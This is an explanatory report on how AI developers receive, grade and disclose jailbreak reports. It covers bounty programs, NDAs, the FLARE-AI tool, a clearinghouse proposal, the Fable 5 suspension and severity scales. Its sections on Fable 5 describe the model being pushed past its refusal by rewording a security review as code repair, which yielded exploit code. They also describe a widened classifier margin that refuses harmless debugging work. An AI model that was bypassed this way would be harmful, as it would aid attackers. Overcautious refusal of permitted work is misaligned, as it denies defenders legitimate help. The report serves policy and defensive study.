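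The first is a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, give the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the problem and name the policy the output violates. If the problem doesn't appear every time, the report should say how often it does, so that the employee checking it knows how many times to try. If a jailbreak works on 30% of tries, an employee who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and may close the report. The chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

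The second proposal is for every developer to run a disclosure program that covers safety problems as well as conventional security flaws. Each developer would publish the program's rules, protect people who follow them, accept anonymous reports and keep in touch with the reporter while working on a fix. An ordinary company email address does little of this. Developers could also pay rewards, as many software companies do.

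The third is a coordination center that would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help. For a flaw in a widely used model, that might include the developer, the companies that host the model and the businesses that build products on it. The center would set a date for telling the public and consider requests for more time.

The proposals depend on one another. A standard form saves little time if every company still requires its own, and a coordination center can't do much if the companies it contacts have nobody to deal with jailbreaks. People affiliated with Google, Microsoft and two bug bounty platforms helped write the paper, which suggests some support in the industry, though their involvement doesn't commit their employers to adopting the proposals.

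### Disclosure of ordinary software flaws

The paper borrows heavily from computer security, where coordinated disclosure has developed over decades. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made photograph can crash a program and let an attacker take over the computer. The researcher reports this privately to the company that makes the program. Its engineers reproduce the crash, find the faulty code and write a patch. The flaw receives a public identification number so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The company releases the patch, and the researcher publishes the details then or soon afterward. If the company does nothing, the researcher can publish when the agreed period ends.

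If 20 companies use the component with the faulty code, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it takes reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. With a coordinator involved, no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

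AI developers follow similar customs when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic aims to notify the people responsible for the software as soon as possible, have a human review each report, and send no more reports than those people can handle.

This procedure works poorly for jailbreaks. Fixes are often partial, so the researcher may not know when the waiting period should end. One company's fix also doesn't protect another company's model, whereas companies that share a faulty component can all install the same corrected version. And people disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, so a company that considers it trivial has little reason to hurry.

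Jailbreaks of hosted models are in one respect easier to deal with than many software flaws, because the developer can repair the model without announcing it. Software companies have to publicize many flaws so that customers will install the patch, and that is one of the usual reasons for publication that doesn't apply to a hosted model.

### Why developers limit their programs

Google has said that programs for disclosing security flaws don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. A bug bounty works best when each report describes one problem that an engineer can fix. If a jailbreak exposes a general weakness in how the model learned to refuse, many reports may describe the same weakness, and paying for each one would achieve little.

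Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repairs need not take so long, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A report can lead to a useful repair even when the underlying weakness remains, as in OpenAI's rounds of repair with the UK AI Security Institute before GPT-5.6 Sol was released.

Google's argument is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but testers still need a suitable place to report them, because long-term work also depends on examples of what went wrong.

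OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. It told researchers that jailbreaks in general were outside the program but that it ran private campaigns for some of them, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

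Trivial reports take time away from serious ones, and AI has made trivial reports easier to produce. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and requires a working demonstration. But a rule that excludes all jailbreaks also excludes the serious ones. A developer could instead ask for a short description first and request the full details only if the jailbreak appears to be universal or to provide real uplift.

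### The channels that companies offer

The best-organized reporting channels are for universal jailbreaks that extract biological information. OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for these into an ongoing private program in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000. Both programs require researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

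Anthropic handles reports of hacking-related jailbreaks differently. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a program for possible hacking-related jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform for bug reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the program's terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit without a nondisclosure agreement, and researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. They may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

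Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just intervened over the model's hacking ability. Biology also gives a reason for more secrecy, because defenses take much longer to prepare than a software patch. That could justify stricter rules about disclosing prompts and answers, though not necessarily about disclosing that a jailbreak existed.

| Channel | What it takes | Who can use it | What the reporter may publish |
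|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | A nondisclosure agreement applies |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | No jailbreak, even a fixed one, without permission |
| Anthropic's hacking program | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, after agreeing on the timing |
| Google's feedback buttons | Individual answers | Any user | No agreement to sign |
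| SpaceXAI's safety address | Model problems | Anyone | No agreement to sign |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for security flaws. They tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. They received no acknowledgment after using the button, and the form carried a warning that Google might not act on reports. Both were for complaints about a particular answer and had no place to describe the method that produced it.

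Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The two researchers say that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass harm. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form in January 2026 for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. They don't mention this form, but it didn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons, and it is of limited use if researchers don't know about it.

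### Confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mostly criticize the nondisclosure agreements. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic lets participants reveal that its program exists and that they take part, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may publish what they submit.

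Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The harmful questions that participants try to get answered show what a would-be bioweapon maker needs to know. Details of the classifiers would help attackers, and so would a working prompt, sometimes even after the company has fixed the flaw. Without a firm confidentiality agreement, a company might also give outsiders less access.

These reasons don't apply to everything the agreements cover. A researcher wouldn't help anyone repeat an attack by saying that a universal jailbreak existed in March and that the company took seven weeks to block it. If every participant needs permission to say this, the public hears about a program's failures only when the company chooses. The company can then advertise that its safeguards withstood a bounty program, and participants who know otherwise can't correct the claim without its permission.

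The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning other companies. Anthropic asks people who find a conventional security flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. The published terms of its jailbreak bounty include no such exception. A participant whose jailbreak also works on Gemini would therefore need Anthropic's permission, or a lawyer's opinion, before telling Google. This is the hardest part of the agreements to defend, because a private warning to another developer reveals nothing to attackers.

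Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. These rules would preserve most of the security benefit, and a company that objected would have to explain what further danger it was preventing.

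They warn that strict agreements may drive researchers away. Some jailbreakers already post their findings on X, where attackers can read them, and others might sell theirs. On the discussion site Hacker News, most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were critical, and one person with relevant interests said that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments don't measure how many capable people stayed away. OpenAI and Anthropic could find out more by asking everyone who started an application and didn't finish it.

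Both critics stand to benefit from open, paid programs, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. But FAR.AI has better contacts than most testers, and Gleave says developers still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix them, so a student with no contacts is unlikely to do better.

They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, usually by rules that outsiders can't see. They want each developer to publish its rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Executives could overrule the expert, but the company would have to count those cases in its published statistics.

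### One finding, three companies

Rivasseau, a researcher at McGill University, used the existing channels to report one kind of jailbreak to the three developers whose models it affected. He describes what happened in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (September 2026).

| Company | What Rivasseau did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emailed the user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20 | No meaningful feedback |
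| OpenAI | Filled in the content report form on May 20 | Replies within days, and support staff passed the report on |
| Google | Reported it twice through Gemini on May 20 | No reply |

Rivasseau found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, so he wrote to employees whose addresses appeared on research papers. One replied and agreed to circulate a detailed report. Rivasseau had used an address that Anthropic's older disclosure policy still listed. He had evidently not seen the company's bug bounty policy of May 7, which directed jailbreak reports to a different address.

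A company can act on a report without replying to it. By early June, Google's model was giving shorter harmful answers, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 with a restriction that Rivasseau had recommended. He would like to think his report contributed, but neither company told him, and he acknowledges that Anthropic may have made the change for other reasons.

This case shows why silence is a problem even when a company is working on a repair. Rivasseau held back his findings to give the developers time to fix the problem, but because Google didn't reply, he couldn't know whether anyone there was working on it. An automatic message with a case number, followed by a note when the company reached a decision, would have been enough to tell him. One researcher's experience with one jailbreak can't establish which company usually responds best.

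### FLARE-AI

Rivasseau had to find three channels and describe the same jailbreak separately in each. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a tool meant to replace that work with one report. They began by examining 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of developers, government agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations.

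Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. The number of questions ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on one from MITRE, a US research organization. Many AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and fewer still had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

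The forms often lacked questions about details the recipients needed. Developers told the team that the name of a model wasn't enough, because the same model may behave differently in an app, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Coordinators wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, since that determines how urgent it is, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included a question about this.

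FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities and can't submit the material, because merely possessing or sending it can be illegal. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

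The tool then produces a report in a format that other organizations' software can read, and suggests a list of recipients. If the reporter names a particular model, for example, the list includes its developer, relevant coordinators and public databases. The reporter can change the list, or download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, so it doesn't hold a collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

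The team released the reporting system on July 1, 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that it could send reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. That is probably its most useful connection for a jailbreak that affects several companies, because CERT/CC has long experience of getting competitors to cooperate.

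The FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues offers no evidence yet that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and the team corrected confusing wording and added missing options. These trials are good evidence about the form, but not about what developers do with the reports. The tool can't make a company such as Google answer the reports it delivers. If it makes reporting much easier, it could lengthen the queue at companies that already struggle to sort serious reports from trivial ones.

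### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one set of rules, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would set a limited period of secrecy and then help the researcher publish. Developers would jointly fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took.

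Researchers would no longer have to give up the right to speak in order to get paid, and no single company could quietly downgrade a report that embarrassed it. The public might benefit most from the statistics, because outsiders currently can't tell a company that fixes jailbreaks in two days from one that ignores them for six months.

The proposal has some difficulties:

- The clearinghouse would have to keep working jailbreaks for the best-defended models while developers repaired them. A thief would find them all in one place, whereas FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports.
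- Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously. Verification makes it harder for criminals to probe the system, but it may deter people who fear a lawsuit or live under a hostile government.
- It would have to decide which developers are affected and which of them to trust. A warning to a careless company could leak before the others had finished their repairs.
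- Developers could refuse to take part. The ones with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose from published statistics and may be the least willing to join.

Parts of a shared system for reporting jailbreaks already exist. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders can't see how much members use it, and independent researchers can't submit anything through it. CERT/CC could take on more jailbreak reports, but it would need specialists who could judge whether a model's answer about a biological virus was accurate. A sensible first step might be a small clearinghouse for universal jailbreaks only. These are rare enough for experts to examine each one, and they are the ones other developers most need to hear about.

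### A hypothetical report

A hypothetical case shows how the reporting channels would work together. A graduate student discovers a technique that gets three companies' models to help with hacking. Company A has an open program like the one for Fable 5, Company B has a private bounty with a nondisclosure agreement, and Company C has only a general safety address.

The student tries 20 prepared requests on each model and gets harmful answers to 13 at A, 11 at B and 16 at C. That is enough to show that the technique isn't a fluke, so the student stops testing and doesn't use any of the answers against a real computer. The student records the exact model versions, the dates, how each request reached the model, and every success and failure.

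If the student joined B's bounty and submitted the technique there first, the agreement might bar the student from warning A and C. The student therefore reads all the terms, sends reports to A and C, and writes to B outside the bounty. In each report, the student mentions that two other companies are affected and proposes publication in 90 days. With a clearinghouse, the student would send one report, which would reach all three companies on the same day.

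Company A replies on day 2. Its engineer tries one request, which fails, but the student had reported that about a third of requests do. The engineer tries several more and reproduces the problem. Company C sends an automated reply. On day 9, Company B offers $20,000 if the student joins its bounty program and signs the agreement. The student asks for an exception to contact the other companies and to give a general description of the problem after the fix. B refuses, so the student gives up the money. B can still use the report to repair its model, but the student may be more selective about whom to tell next time.

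On day 14, having heard nothing more from C, the student asks CERT/CC for help. Its staff know somebody in C's security department, and a week later C confirms that it is working on the problem. The student could have filled in CERT/CC's form at the start, as FLARE-AI would have suggested.

Company A reports a fix on day 35, and Company B reports one on day 60. With the companies' permission, the student retests both models. At A, the original technique now fails on all 20 requests, and small variations of it succeed on one. At B, the original also fails, but variations succeed on seven. B considers the matter closed because the prompt in the report no longer works. The student sends B the seven successful variations, and B strengthens its classifier.

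On day 85, C asks for another 45 days. The student weighs the risk that attackers will find the technique during that time against the risk of publishing while C's users are exposed. C has shown a partly finished fix and given a date, so the student agrees to 30 days. If C had never replied, the student would have had a stronger case for publishing the results on day 90, though still not the method.

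The student's paper appears on day 120. It names the products and versions, gives the success rates before and after each repair, and lists how long each company took to reply and to fix the problem. It describes the weakness in general terms and omits the prompts, because one variation still works on company A's model. A reviewer at the conference checks the full records in confidence. The student also asks each company for comment. Company A calls the jailbreak minor because it gave little help beyond what free tools already provide. Company C, whose model was the most capable of the three, calls it serious.

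## Judging severity: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two companies can sincerely disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, because the AI industry has had no common way to grade severity. In June 2026, such a disagreement kept one of the world's most capable models offline for more than two weeks.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Most public information about the next three days comes from unnamed people on both sides of the dispute, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. One, a source close to Anthropic, said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

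On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed it with the White House by phone. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so people wondered why it had called officials. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. It is still unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

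Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed Anthropic to act without showing it their evidence.

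The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were unavailable by about 10 p.m. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check nationality.

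An export control was a strange remedy for a jailbreak. Axios reported that Anthropic already kept the models from foreign adversaries, so the order mainly extended the restriction to allies and foreigners living in the US. An American criminal could legally have kept his account. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered.

### What Amazon's researchers found

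Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a committee that advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order. When she published Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

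By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as one for code repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so the repaired code also shows an attacker where the flaw was. Anthropic at first mentioned only a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. This code may be what Moussouris meant by a test script, since a common way to test a repair is to run the attack and check that it no longer works.

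Moussouris says this was not a bypass of the safeguards. It was a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the model refused one wording and answered another, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5. If Anthropic's results are right, these particular answers added almost no risk.

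### The government's side

The government has published little of its reasoning. CNAS quotes the government's description of the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reportedly concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none exceeded Mythos's level.

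That last remark helps explain why Anthropic's comparison didn't reassure officials. They were worried about the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict, and the Amazon researchers had mostly given the model easy problems. A reworded request that gets the model to find an easy flaw might also get it to find a very difficult one. Comparing the answers in the report with those of weaker models can't rule this out. Someone would have to try the same rewording on problems that only Mythos 5 could solve. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test.

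The government may also have known more than it has released. CNAS wrote that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak. Axios reported the other companies' calls but not what the companies had found.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. This criticism is fair if Anthropic had the evidence by Friday morning, but much less so if, as Anthropic says, the government had given it only verbal evidence.

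Anthropic objected that withdrawing a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing new models if it were applied as a general rule. A standard that every product fails can't be used to tell dangerous products from safe ones, and the UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to act under a law with a transparent and fair process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favors stricter oversight of AI, also asked Congress for such a law.

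Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic. Kahn relays an unnamed source's complaint, first reported by Axios, that Anthropic had consulted someone the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris. Both accounts make it harder to trust a severity rating from the administration or Anthropic alone, but neither is evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

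### Moussouris's argument

Moussouris mainly argues that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. Defenders find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and they need AI to help with all three. In her view, removing this ability would make the model worse at defense, while attackers can use a different model.

Moussouris had seen a similar mistake before. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between dozens of countries on controlling exports of weapons and related technology, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The wording was so broad that it also covered sharing information about flaws and attacks in progress. She spent years in the US group that renegotiated the wording and eventually won exemptions for defenders.

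About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Fable 5. Most of them can't have read the Amazon report, so the letter doesn't confirm her description of it. The signers also said rival models could do the same kind of review, and the letter is better evidence for that because they use those models in their work.

Events have supported some of her argument. She predicted that foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, and by December Kimi K3.1 Pro had done about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Her claim that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was too strong, since Anthropic did block it, but she was right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

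Her argument works best for flaws that many models can find. Attackers can find these anyway, so refusing to help mostly hurts the people trying to repair them. If only one model can find a flaw, that model's safeguards may be the only thing keeping the flaw from attackers. Early access then helps defenders only if somebody maintains the software and users install the patch. Anthropic roughly follows this distinction, since it wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find and to refuse when they can't.

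### The repair and its cost

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, these organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the earlier safeguards, even though the department issued its order because those safeguards had failed.

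When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, among other models, could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique barely hinders an attacker who wants the flaws in the Amazon report. The repair is useful only if the technique would also have worked on harder problems that Fable 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't.

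The cost comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing an exploit, which security professionals do under contract and criminals do without one.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
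- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches.

The classifier should block the first two groups. Anthropic also sets it to block many requests in the third group and some in the fourth, because a request that looks harmless might not be. This safety margin was already wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model, and the new classifier refuses even more harmless requests during routine coding.

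A wider margin can make a classifier refuse many more harmless requests. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99% and refuses 2%. The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests and refuses about 15,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 375 for each additional harmful request it stops. Those refusals could be well justified if the 40 requests include an attack on a hospital, but not if all 40 people would have got the same answer elsewhere.

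In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the trade is bad because debugging is defenders' daily work and most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government doesn't single them out next. She would keep some safeguards but remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

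The margin is hard to shrink because Anthropic classes a request to search for flaws as high-risk or low-risk depending on whether other models could find the same flaws. Nobody knows this before the search, and a classifier that read the answer would still need information about what every rival model can do. Blocking a lot of ordinary work is a crude way to deal with that uncertainty, but it isn't obvious what would be better, apart from checking who the user is.

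The margin also means a jailbreak can defeat a safeguard without being dangerous. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor because each one reached only things the company had blocked as a precaution. But Anthropic also decides where the margin ends, which is one reason outsiders want a shared scale.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined a severity scale on June 30 and then published a fuller draft written with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first.

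The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
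- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that finds only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets 0.

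The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. The assessor may then raise this level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something severe in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a fix is unlikely soon; or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another unfixed one.

The floor makes sense because a narrow, unreliable technique can get a low total and still reveal one disastrous flaw. It also stops a company from calculating an embarrassing score and then explaining it away, though the company can still choose low scores to begin with.

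A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring, because a jailbreak without uplift adds no harm. The choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain is therefore the most important decision in the procedure.

For example, two reasonable people assessing the jailbreak in the Amazon report could differ by one point on capability gain and so disagree about whether to worry at all. On Anthropic's account, the gain was zero, so the jailbreak's level would be CJS-0. An assessor who thought the technique might work on somewhat harder flaws could give it 1 instead. The total could then be substantial, because the technique was easy to use and by June 15 anyone could read about it in the press, which would give it high scores for ease and discoverability.

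### The same flaw at different times

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free component that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell at different times. This report adds the middle row of the table to show what happens in between.

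| When the model finds the flaw | What else can find it | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021, before anyone else | Nothing, by assumption | High |
| A few days after disclosure | Anyone who reads the public reports, and the first scanners | Low |
| Today | Every scanner | None, so CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing each time, but the score changes because other tools can now do it too. The rule therefore scores marginal risk, and it gives sensible answers for a single well-known flaw. A grade needs a date, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 that deserved a high score in July might deserve a lower one in December, now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

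The assessor also has to judge carefully what the model contributed. Finding Log4Shell today gives an attacker nothing new because the flaw is already public, but a model that could attack thousands of unpatched servers without supervision would still save a criminal a great deal of work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a technique can also count as severe under the draft if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. This criterion matters for cases like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude seems to have supplied labor rather than secret knowledge.

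A more serious problem with a moving baseline is that developers can use each other's vulnerabilities as an excuse not to fix their own. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and someone jailbreaks both. A's assessor gives a capability gain of 0 because attackers could use B's model, and B's assessor does the same because of A's. Neither company hurries to fix its model, even though attackers would lose the ability altogether if both models were fixed.

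The baseline can also rise gradually. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a jailbreak of each one adds only slightly to what attackers already have. Every score is low, but after ten releases attackers are far better off than they were at the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

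One improvement would be to count only tools that nobody can take back, such as search engines, published software and open-weight models. A rival's hosted model would count only if it gave the same answer to a plain request and its developer approved of that answer. An assessor could also report a second score against a fixed date, say January 2026, to reveal gradual changes.

### CNAS's alternative

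CNAS published a different scheme on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

| CNAS's axis | What it measures | Nearest axis in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many in several fields | Breadth, but only within hacking |
| Depth | Whether it works for one exchange, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None |
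| Unlocks | How dangerous the answers are, from harmless or already available to severe and otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working while the model spends hours inside a network is much more useful to a hacker than one that gets a single forbidden paragraph. Anthropic's assessors could consider depth under capability gain, but they might forget to. CNAS's diffusion axis also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the prompt itself, which matters because many more people can use a prompt than can apply a technique.

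CNAS doesn't provide a scoring system or explain how to weigh a deep but secret jailbreak against a shallow public one. It asks only that the response match the risk. Responses range from patching the jailbreak to requiring proof of identity to shutting off public access, and the government could also help likely targets defend themselves. In the Fable 5 case, officials went straight to nearly the strongest of these responses before anyone had agreed on how severe the jailbreak was.

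Neither scheme has an axis for how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty program 0DIN, includes one called "blast radius" and gives a higher score to a technique that breaks ten models than to one that breaks a single model. This is compatible with Anthropic's practice of giving a lower score when other models can do the same thing. A jailbreak adds nothing if other models answer the plain request, but it is more dangerous if it unlocks those models too, and several companies then have to repair it. An assessor needs to find out whether other models answer the plain request or only the jailbreak.

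### Whether adding the scores makes sense

The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on the number of people who use it multiplied by what each of them gains, so adding scores looks like a mistake. It isn't necessarily one. If each extra point means that the underlying quantity is several times larger, the scores work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers:

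log(users × harm per user) = log(users) + log(harm per user)

This also explains why a capability gain of zero needs its own rule. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, but zero has no logarithm, so no ordinary score for capability gain could cancel out the other three scores.

The method works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis. The scores in the next table are invented, and each axis is assumed to run from 0 to 4.

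| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous trick that helps a little | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Secret technique that helps experts a lot | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

The famous trick gets the higher total. But suppose the damage from one successful attack can vary by a factor of about a million, from saving the attacker an afternoon to causing a national blackout. Over four points, each point of capability gain then multiplies the damage by about 32. If only eighty times as many people succeed with a public jailbreak as with a secret one, each point of discoverability multiplies the number who succeed by about 3. Each point for breadth and ease might also represent a factor of about 3.

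On those assumptions, the secret technique's three extra points of capability gain multiply its danger by 32 × 32 × 32, or about 33,000. The trick's five extra points on the other axes multiply its danger by 3^5, or 243. The secret technique is therefore more than 100 times as dangerous, despite its lower total. An assessor could raise the secret technique's level by hand but couldn't lower the trick's, because the total sets a minimum level.

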